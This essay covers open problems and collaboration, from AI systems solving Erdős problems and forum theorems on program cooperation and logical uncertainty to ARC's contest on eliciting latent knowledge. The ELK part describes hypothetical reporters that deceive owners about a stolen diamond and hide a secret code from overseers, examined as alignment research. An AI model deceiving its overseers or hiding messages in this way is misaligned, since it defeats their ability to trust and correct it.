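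A public offer can also reach people the sponsor would never have asked. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Jeppesen and Lakhani examined 166 scientific problems that companies had put to more than 12,000 outside scientists. Solvers were more likely to win the further a problem was from their field.

### One list, with a thread for each problem

Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started collecting Erdős's problems in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. He put a couple of hundred on a website, mainly for his own use. Where Erdős had been vague, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the question. From January 2024 through August 2025, 111 problems on the site moved from "open" to "solved", some because a reader had found or verified an old proof.

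In August 2025 Bloom added comments to the site's problem pages. That November, Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on problem 1102. Terence Tao replied that the argument had a flaw, but after a quick exchange van Doorn convinced him that it was correct. This is much closer to what Timothy Gowers had wanted in 2009 than Polymath1 was, since neither man needed to know the other or to follow a discussion of hundreds of comments. Each problem page is a small project, and most are simple enough to understand in a few minutes.

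On the site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional has searched for a published solution without finding one. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of these problems. More people then began trying AI on the listed problems.

Two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, fed batches of problems to GPT-5.2. They found that it made little progress when they described a problem as unsolved, so they presented the problem as easier. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and described it as probably the first solution by an AI working alone. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977.

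Their next attempt succeeded. By 4 January 2026 they had a solution to problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier one. GPT-5.2 Pro produced the argument, and Barreto used Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, to check the logic. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, had ChatGPT write up the result.

Price says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the models' output. Barreto helps him find people who can, and in May the two co-authored a paper with Tao and others settling problem 1196. Bloom was surprised that, up to then, most new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, not from companies with stronger ones.

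### New proofs, old proofs and failures

Tao started a public log on GitHub of what AI systems had contributed to the problems. It separates AI-generated solutions from literature searches, which matters because problem 333 appeared for several hours to have an AI-generated solution. But people mostly report what worked, so such a log can't be used to calculate a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint about the wider evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

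Attempts on a fixed list avoid much of this difficulty.

| Who ran the attempt | Problems tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind team, January 2026 | 700 from Bloom's list | 4 new solutions, 9 forgotten ones found |
| Google DeepMind team, May 2026 | 353 already stated in Lean | 9 settled |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, on problems open in August 2026 | 68 chosen for interest and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra 2, four other models 0 |
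| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 across mathematics | 372 results, about 63% of them full solutions |

In January, then, AI systems were more useful for finding existing solutions than for producing new ones. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), which reports the May attempt, gives a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that applies to every problem tried, each success cost about $10,000, as much as Erdős's largest prize.

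The count of nine successes also slightly overstates the result. Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine statements to seven problems and judged four of these clearly solved. The answer to one of the others depended on which definition of "density" was used. The agent disproved the statement for one definition and proved it for a second, while a third version stayed open. For another problem, the agent had settled only a variant.

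Bloom had long criticised the use of his list as a benchmark because the problems vary so much. Many that AI solved were obscure until the site revived interest in them, and they needed only small changes to well-known methods. The 68 in the table are his attempt to name the interesting ones beforehand. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a Lean proof, so a model could find a correct argument and still fail to formalize it in time. Such scores also become outdated quickly. djbinder reports that in November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

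### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but arranging them as two unit-sided equilateral triangles that share a side gives five.

For large n, a square grid with the right spacing has many pairs of points at distance 1. If neighbouring points are one fifth of a unit apart, a distance of 1 is five steps along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Every point far enough from the edge then has 12 points at distance 1, so the grid has about six pairs for each point. With larger grids and well-chosen spacing, the number of pairs per point grows without limit, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better.

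On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that the company described the model as general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics. The proof used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Nine mathematicians, including Bloom and Gowers, commented on the proof in a companion paper that also gave a streamlined version. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the journal that published Polymath1's theorem, "without any hesitation".

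Within weeks, people had substantially improved on the model's result. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture is roughly that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. An AI proof can therefore lead to further research by people, provided they can understand it.

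The pace then rose sharply. According to djbinder, by early December AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count only 78 counterexamples like the one for unit distances among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, and say the release covers 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest.

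### What is scarce when proofs are cheap

Erdős paid for proofs because they were the hard part. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work shifts to the people who choose what to prove and interpret the answers.

Bloom's site is the clearest example of the first kind. Erdős's questions had been scattered over more than a thousand papers for decades, and AI companies took an interest once the questions were collected in usable form. Even then, choosing the 68 harder problems meant deciding which of several candidate questions best captured the spirit of an ambiguous one, a choice no proof assistant can make.

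Checking that a formal statement matches the original takes the same kind of judgement. Adamczewski and Bloom's checking program accepts only proofs of the exact statement they supplied, so Bloom personally reviewed each statement that software had translated into Lean for the benchmark. This is much harder at OpenAI's scale. About 42% of the October results came with complete Lean proofs, but Leech and colleagues report that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

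Understanding the answers may be the slowest part. Bloom complains that AI is finding, checking and writing up proofs in papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Van Doorn instead takes an idea from a model, digests it, simplifies it and tries to generalise it. He thinks his final proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October want departments to reward such work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends credit for posing new questions, for formalization and for turning verified AI proofs into readable mathematics, and less emphasis on being first to prove something.

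In alignment theory, easily produced proofs help most with well-posed problems such as Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture. They would help less with corrigibility, where machine-proved theorems about every existing definition would mainly add to what people have to read.

### The dispute over understanding

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published a declaration against the race to solve famous problems. They argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real aim of conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground". More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

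There is some evidence for this on Bloom's site. Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can do it. Tao has also stepped back from the community, to get work done. People also learn from problems they fail to solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He got nowhere, but noticed that taking successive differences of the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 three times gives a row of sixes. This helped him understand difference sequences far better when he later met them at school.

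Gowers agrees with the medallists that mathematics is in crisis, but he declined to sign because he thinks mathematicians have different aims. In his view, some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding in order to solve problems. He did not want to call the second attitude wrong.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains sharper criticism. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have never fully understood, and that some accepted proofs are already too long for any one person to understand in full. He sees formally verified AI proofs as more tools of the same kind. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal, but points out that universities have for decades rewarded people for the number of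 papers they publish. He finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well in it.

A separate group, the Association for Human Mathematics, objected to OpenAI's October release, saying that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, rejects that complaint, though he wants human understanding kept at the centre. He expects that people who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do a lot with them. One reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) supports him. Roman Sauer describes finding his favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems.

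Nguyen's argument is strongest where people only need to know whether a statement is true to build on it safely. It is weaker in alignment theory, where someone has to understand which assumptions a theorem's conclusion depends on and whether real systems meet them.

### Projects that mix people and agents

Bloom's comment section is probably the closest thing to a Polymath project of people and AI systems that has produced results. On problem 728, two AI systems found and checked a proof, two people guided them, and a third had the result written up. Nobody designed this division of labour, and it worked on one small problem at a time.

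Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) built Prove2Me, a platform where a person starts a "mission" to formalize some mathematics and AI agents belonging to many users contribute Lean proofs, which other agents can reuse. It is closer to the Equational Theories Project than to Polymath1, since Lean checks the proofs and the missions aim to formalize mathematics. A public platform may have trouble keeping ahead of private efforts. About a week after Prove2Me appeared, Anthropic announced that agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days of largely autonomous work. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) concludes that the harder problem is now organisational, and proposes a shared workspace where members of a research group bring their own agents and every message and result has a permanent address.

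Gil Kalai's planned Polymath projects with AI would be a more direct test, because they aim at open problems. An earlier formalization project suggests that the hosts should settle in advance who gets credit and who tidies up the proofs. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the project's leaders coordinated volunteers through social media and weekly video calls. An AI company joined openly, then went silent and worked in secret. The leaders worried that if the company took the credit, nobody would have a reason to tidy up its long, narrowly focused proofs so that others could build on them. The company later agreed to share credit with the team and promised to help revise the code in the open.

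## Theorems that grew out of forum discussion in agent foundations

LessWrong opened in early 2009, within weeks of Polymath1's first comments. Its readers soon took up research mathematics too, but they had no host to choose the problem and no rules for taking part. In 2015 MIRI opened a smaller site for technical posts, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which the AI Alignment Forum replaced in 2018. The best-documented theorems to come out of these discussions concern a game between computer programs, and the old posts show fairly clearly who contributed what.

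### Programs that read each other's code

In episode 49 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a game in which two strangers each choose, once, between taking $1 and giving the other player $3.

| | Other player gives | Other player takes |
|---|---|---|
| **You give** | $3 each | You $0, other $4 |
| **You take** | You $4, other $0 | $1 each |

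Whatever the other player does, taking leaves you $1 better off. So two selfish players both take and get $1 each, although each would have got $3 if both had given. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which giving is cooperating and taking is defecting.

Now suppose each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Cooperation is then possible, for example with a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. A player facing this program earns $3 by submitting a copy of it and at most $1 by submitting anything else.

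Economists and computer scientists found this program several times from 1984 onwards. Its weakness is that an extra space in one copy makes both players defect. A more flexible program might run the other player's code and make the same choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, came to the problem independently. In *Reformalizing PD*, he suggested that programs could cooperate with any program that began with the same block of code. He claimed that every author would have a reason to add the block, but withdrew the claim after a reader pointed out that adding it gives up any chance to exploit the others. He also asked whether programs that could only simulate each other, with access to random numbers, could do better than always defecting.

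Oesterheld's later work on simulation uses randomness in this way. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 1/ε levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each of the others copies that choice.

In August 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which combined several ideas from the forum. Dai imagined an AI system that knows its own source code and treats making a decision as choosing what that code returns. The choice also determines the output of every copy of the code and of every logically equivalent program. This made it natural to ask what an AI system could prove about another program's choice. Dai left as an open problem how such a system should handle mathematical facts it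 had not yet worked out.

Slepnev replaced simulation with proof in *AI cooperation in practice*. His programs search through all proofs up to some enormous length, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that both will make the same choice. He thought he could prove that two of them would cooperate, but warned that he had studied the relevant logic for only four days. Some readers insisted that the search would be circular and fail, while others checked the argument.

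Six people, including Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, developed the idea at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. Their paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), credits the central theorem to an unpublished draft by Slepnev and thanks Dai and the LessWrong readers who commented on a preprint.

### Löb's theorem and FairBot

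The proof uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so Peano arithmetic can express facts about them, including facts about its own proofs. Let □P stand for "Peano arithmetic proves P". Martin Löb proved the following theorem in 1955:

If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The condition □P → P means that if Peano arithmetic proves P, then P is true. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this seemingly harmless condition for every P. Suppose P is the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P means that Peano arithmetic never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that it is consistent. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

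FairBot is a program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Suppose two FairBots meet. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

1. By the definition of FairBot, Peano arithmetic proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. Any proof of "A and B" contains a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
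3. Putting these together, Peano arithmetic proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".

So the proof that each FairBot searches for exists, and both cooperate. They avoid the infinite loop because neither has to simulate the other. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will too. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

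The argument does not depend on cooperation being the better outcome because, as Oesterheld points out, "cooperate" and "defect" are just labels. If two programs each defect whenever they can prove that the other will defect, the same reasoning shows that both will defect. The designer has to choose which of the two outcomes the programs try to prove.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, when it could score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot must search for this second proof in a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. Two of the researchers also wrote software that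 checked the paper's results.

They could not find a useful sense in which any of these programs is the best possible. They also asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate, and answered "no, not yet", mainly because real agents cannot count on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code. The searches would also take far too long in practice.

A real program must stop searching at some point, so analyzing it requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Slepnev had stated one in his draft but left its proof blank. Critch (2016) proved such a theorem and used it to show that FairBots with limited resources still cooperate, as long as they search far enough. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

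### Payor's lemma

Andrew Critch kept looking for simpler arguments. In November 2022 he asked LessWrong readers for a new proof of Löb's theorem that would be easier to illustrate. The following February he published *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, which used a lemma by James Payor to avoid the theorem altogether:

If Peano arithmetic proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, a follow-up post, explains the lemma in everyday terms. Here x means that everyone in a group cooperates, and the group is trustworthy if □x → x holds, that is, if everyone will cooperate when there is a proof that they will. The lemma's assumption is that a proof of the group's trustworthiness is enough to make everyone cooperate.

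The proof needs only two rules about □. If Peano arithmetic proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. And if P → Q and P are both provable, then so is Q. Peano arithmetic proves each of these lines:

1. x → (□x → x), because if x is true, anything implies it.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by applying the two rules to line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
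5. □(□x → x), because line 4 is provable.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

To use the lemma, each member of the group searches for a proof of □x → x and cooperates if it finds one. If all members do this, line 3 holds and everyone cooperates. Critch estimated that this takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem.

Payor's lemma is an example of how the forum handled a small, finished piece of mathematics. After posting, Critch noticed that he had assumed more than he needed, and he simplified the statement. A reader added a second proof based on possible worlds, a standard tool of modal logic. A month later, Payor posted five related constructions in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*. He said he would like to write a more accessible explanation but had only this for now.

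Another reader of Critch's post thought academics should be able to cite the lemma but didn't see how, and asked if it was on a preprint server. Anyone who knows modal logic can check the six-line proof in a few minutes, so the lack of peer review is little reason to doubt it. But researchers who don't read LessWrong are unlikely to find it.

### The mathematician who could be trolled

The question that Dai set aside in 2009 is known as logical uncertainty. Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π may reasonably think there is a one in ten chance that it is a 7, even though the definition of π already fixes the digit. Ordinary probability theory rules out this kind of doubt because a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so every consequence of the axioms has to be as certain as the axioms themselves.

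One possible remedy is to start with probabilities that respect only simple logical relations, then update them by Bayes' rule as proofs come in. Abram Demski found a serious flaw in this approach while working on it, which he described in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. A "troll" who never lies but chooses which theorems to reveal can push the reasoner's confidence in an unproved statement arbitrarily low or high.

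Suppose the reasoner gives an unproved statement x a probability of one half. The troll picks a theorem t that the reasoner has not yet recognised as true and also gives a probability of one half, independently of x. Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t", and the troll reveals a proof of this implication. The reasoner now rules out the case in which x is true and t is false, which had a probability of one quarter. This lowers the probability of x to one third, and its odds from 1:1 to 1:2, although the troll has revealed nothing that counts against x.

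The troll can repeat this with new theorems, and ten rounds reduce the probability of x to about one in a thousand. Proofs of "not x implies t" raise it again.

A suitable t always exists. If every theorem had a probability above one half given x, then every refutable statement would have a probability below one half, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate theorems from refutable statements by calculating these probabilities, but logicians have proved that no program can do this. Demski credits this argument mainly to Scott Garrabrant, and extended it by showing that the problem remains when the reasoner updates on the fact that t is provable instead of on t itself.

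The troll made the problem vivid, but Demski was more worried that a reasoner might mislead itself in the same way through an unlucky choice of which proofs to look at first.

By early 2018 the mathematician Sam Eisenstat had found a solution, which Demski wrote up in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Eisenstat's method draws mathematical statements at random, one at a time, with every possible statement having some chance of being drawn. It adds each statement to a list unless simple propositional logic shows that it contradicts those already there. The probability of a statement is the chance that it appears somewhere in the resulting list.

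Demski had proposed much the same lottery years before. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list as the order in which the reasoner learns things, and Demski commented in the post, "Why didn't I think of that?" When the fifth proof arrives, the reasoner updates not only on the statement being true but also on its coming fifth.

The troll's trick now fails. Whatever the troll has revealed so far, the next statement comes from the same lottery, minus the statements already ruled out. If x is still undecided and started with a 0.1% chance of being drawn, it has at least that chance of being drawn next, so its probability cannot fall below 0.1%. If "not x" also started with a 0.1% chance, the probability of x cannot rise above 99.9%. The probabilities also eventually settle at values that depend only on which statements nature reveals, not on their order.

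That still leaves a wide range. *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a cartoon version from March 2018, calls a different approach, logical induction, the gold standard for logical uncertainty. But Eisenstat had answered a precise question that Demski had asked in public.

Demski's first post also drew on conversations outside the forum. It reports a remark from a discussion at MIRI, that the reasoner ought to consider where its information comes from, and a suggestion from a group chat. Demski was also the post's most persistent critic. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, he sketched an argument that trolling is fairly easy, which ruled out some other ways of avoiding it. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he explained where he now thought his own assumptions had been wrong.

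### Logical induction

The most substantial result on logical uncertainty came from a small team at MIRI. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) open *Logical Induction* by asking how much Zhang's bound on prime gaps should raise confidence in the twin prime conjecture. They note that a major obstacle was not knowing what would count as a satisfactory answer. Researchers had instead listed properties that good reasoning should have, some of which date to 1950 or earlier.

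The team replaced the list with a single criterion, based on a hypothetical stock market with a share for every mathematical statement. Each share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the probability the reasoner assigns to that statement. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

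Many of the desired properties follow from this. If a statement and its negation both cost 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and is sure to receive $1, so those prices cannot last. If the market kept charging 30 cents for the claim that a late digit of π is a 7, a trader could profit by repeatedly selling such shares. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless somebody finds a fast way to predict the digits.

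The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines the possible traders into one firm and each day searches for prices at which the firm can gain very little, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because traders must change their orders smoothly as prices change. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result theoretically interesting but impractical, because the algorithm is extremely inefficient and may take a very long time to reach sensible prices.

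Forum discussion contributed little to the central proof but helped considerably in bringing the people together. Garrabrant wrote his first LessWrong post in June 2013. That December he described an idea about logical uncertainty to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the same problem. They started a study group in Los Angeles and visited MIRI in August 2014. The following year, writing posts for the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum became an important way for Garrabrant to motivate himself to do research.

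By then he had two algorithms, one that gave sensible odds on statements that look random, such as claims about distant digits, and another that reached logically consistent beliefs in the limit. He spent months trying to get both properties in a single algorithm. In February 2016, while walking to work, he realised that both algorithms were special cases of a market that no gambler can beat. He and Jessica Taylor proved the core of the result at MIRI that day, and the team spent the next six months refining the theory.

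LessWrong introduced people who then did most of the work in person. This is almost the reverse of Polymath1, where strangers could watch an argument develop but the final group already knew one another. It is hard to say whether the people who met through LessWrong would have found each other anyway, but Garrabrant had no contact with MIRI when he wrote his first post, and he had a full-time job two and a half years later.

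### Checking, follow-up and academic uptake

Readers caught other mistakes besides the error in Slepnev's first post. A reader, benelliott, showed that another of Slepnev's results, about fair outcomes in games between programs, fails with more than two players. When Slepnev posted his draft paper in *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, a reader went through it line by line and found several unjustified assumptions about the lengths of proofs. Slepnev accepted most of these criticisms. Others gave detailed advice on notation and definitions to Slepnev, who had said he had no clue about academic writing.

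Votes did not reliably show which comments were right. In the thread on Slepnev's proof-search puzzle, one participant complained that mistaken criticisms were gaining votes even after others had refuted them, while correct replies stayed near zero. Voters mostly corrected this after the complaint. Harder arguments could stay in doubt for longer. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, a post from November 2023, tried to extend the lemma from certainty to probability. It now opens with a note in which its author stands by only "some of the core intuitions".

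The forum was worse at turning results into papers. Slepnev never published his draft, and producing the 2014 paper took a MIRI workshop and six authors. That paper had only modest academic success. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites it as a preprint, alongside a workshop version, LaVictoire (2014), that lists the authors in a different order.

Oesterheld thinks game theorists have neglected the subject because people cannot read each other's source code, so the setting seems strange to them. He also reports that when he presented a later paper at a conference, a game theorist was surprised that nobody had formally defined the "robustness" these programs are supposed to have. Slepnev had tried to state precisely that cooperation survives minor changes to the code while writing his draft, but the obvious definition applied equally well to the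 fragile program that recognises only exact copies. Barasz and colleagues made part of the idea precise by proving that their agents respond only to an opponent's behaviour. According to Oesterheld, robustness is still mostly an intuitive notion.

Academics have since taken some interest, partly because AI agents make the setting less strange. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation in an appendix. Logical induction reached outsiders faster. The n-Category Café, a blog for research mathematicians, introduced it in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) the same month the paper appeared. The team also wrote a much shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017). They were employed as full-time researchers, which gave them the time and a reason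 to do this that forum contributors often lacked.

### MIRI's turn to secrecy

The team spent six months tidying up logical induction, and for much of that time was unsure whether to make the result public. MIRI turned this caution into a policy in November 2018, when its director, Nate Soares, announced that most results from its new research would stay private unless somebody specifically decided to release them.

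Soares's main worry was that a better understanding of how minds work could help other people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to align it. He also wanted researchers to follow ideas without stopping to ask whether they were safe to share, and to spend less time explaining themselves to outsiders. He acknowledged that the policy had drawbacks. MIRI would get less outside criticism, donors would find its work harder to judge, and it would be harder to attract new researchers and find collaborators.

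The history of the forums suggests that these drawbacks of secrecy were substantial. Garrabrant came to MIRI through public discussion, and readers improved Slepnev's arguments without pay. The benefits of secrecy are harder to assess, because success would mean that nobody else made a dangerous discovery. None of the theorems described here seems to have helped anyone build more capable AI, but people chose to publish them, so they are weak evidence about what MIRI held back.

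In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017, which the policy was mainly meant to protect, had largely failed. Most research programmes in a new field fail, so this one might also have failed in the open, but the policy means that outsiders cannot learn much from the failure. Polymath5's participants also gave up, but they left a reduction that Tao could use. Some of MIRI's work on agent foundations continued in public, including much of Garrabrant's.

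### Where the discussion happens now

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are still the main public places for this kind of mathematics. People were still posting about Payor's lemma in November 2025 and March 2026, and Wentworth and Lorell announced the bounty on their conjecture there. More of the work now also appears in papers. For 2025, the Shallow Review lists ten papers under agent foundations, ten on natural abstractions, six on the learning-theoretic agenda and four on agents that modify themselves.

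Posing a problem on the forum no longer guarantees a discussion. In LessWrong's *Open Problems*, an index of posts on unsolved questions, Yudkowsky's 2013 post about self-modifying agents has 259 comments, and a 2012 post by Benya Fallenstein, who later co-wrote the FairBot paper, has 85. The three posts from 2025 have none. The index is incomplete, and one of those three only asks for help with submitting a paper, but another is a guide to contributing to theoretical research on reward learning, the sort of invitation that once started long technical threads.

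## The contest on eliciting latent knowledge and other prizes for ideas

A sponsor can pay people to work on an open problem if posting it is no longer enough to attract them. In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered cash for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows. ARC had received 197 proposals by mid-February. It paid $274,000 for the best ones, but none of the proposals solved the problem.

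### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem with a story about a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and traps that its owners leave an AI system to operate them. Part of the system, called the predictor, predicts what the security camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. The owners judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve of.

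Some of those actions lose the diamond but hide the loss from the camera, for example by replacing the diamond with a fake or putting a picture in front of the lens. The predictor must have taken the trick into account to predict the video. In this sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, and ARC wanted a way to make it answer truthfully.

The obvious method is to add a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. The owners train it on simple cases in which they are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. But two very different reporters would answer the simple cases correctly. One, a direct translator, converts the predictor's internal state into terms that people use. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks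 whether it is inside the vault. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

The two give the same answers in every case that people understand, so the training data cannot distinguish between them. If the owners mislabel even one case, the human simulator gets the better score, because it reproduces their mistake. Once the system's actions become too complicated for people to follow, the simulator will report that the diamond is safe whenever the video looks convincing.

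### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for better methods by playing a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a situation where it might fail. The builder explains what an honest reporter would do there, and the breaker describes a dishonest one that the method could produce instead. The builder can then argue that the situation is implausible, or ask for more details to look for a contradiction. If the breaker's case survives, the builder has to propose another method.

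In a counterexample, the reporter must give a plainly wrong answer to a concrete question, even though the AI system understands the question and knows the right answer. The situation does not have to be likely, because ARC wanted methods that would keep working however capable AI systems became. It feared that a less reliable method might break down too quickly for anyone to replace it. Holden Karnofsky, in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, also saw a practical advantage in this standard, since researchers can get through many ideas quickly when one conceivable failure is enough to reject an idea.

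In one round, the builder penalises any reporter that would work equally well with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this to testing a Chinese translator suspected of fraud with a recording in Japanese. An honest translator can't translate it, while a fraud who tells clients what they want to hear carries on as before. The breaker replies with a human simulator that first checks whether it is connected to its usual predictor, and gives inconsistent answers if it is not. This reporter passes the test and still misleads its owners about the diamond.

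As in mathematics, one counterexample refutes a general claim, but the moves are less precise. Christiano and colleagues leave out details, much as mathematicians leave a proof informal when they expect they could fill in the steps. People still have to judge whether an imagined situation makes sense and whether it really differs from an earlier one. The problem is therefore more precise than corrigibility in general, but it is not well-posed.

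### A $20,000 idea and its counterexample

One of the entries that won $20,000, the largest prize ARC paid, started from the difference between gradual and sudden changes. Suppose a thief steals the diamond while raising a screen that shows a film of the vault with the diamond still in place. On the first attempt the screen takes one second to go up, on the next half a second, then a quarter, and so on. The camera records the movement on the first nine attempts. On the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames and the video looks normal.

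Events in the vault hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answers about both. A human simulator, however, reports nine times that the diamond is gone and then reports that it is safe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the idea as penalising reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly.

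The breaker replies that a small change in the internal state might correspond to a large change in the world. For instance, if the predictor describes the world in sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. An honest translator's answers would then constantly make large jumps, and the penalty could favour the human simulator.

The builder might try to train a predictor that represents the world more smoothly, but even a natural description of the world contains jumps. For example, a small change in a ball's momentum can make an abrupt difference to where the ball is a few seconds later. ARC could not find a definition of smoothness that avoided such problems.

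About half of the prize-winning entries were versions of another idea, that of rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The breaker's first reply is that a dishonest reporter could give people false answers while using its choice of words as a secret code to pass information to the second system. Some entrants blocked this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. ARC replied that the reporter could hide its code in details that the video does not show, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. This reply required a new pessimistic assumption, so ARC gave prizes to the entries that forced it to make one, and only honourable mentions to those that the simple code defeated.

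### The prizes and a shared award

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered more money for ideas that were harder to refute. An entry earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had already described. The top prize of $50,000, which nobody won, was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or required a new idea to refute. The announcement listed no separate prize for a full solution.

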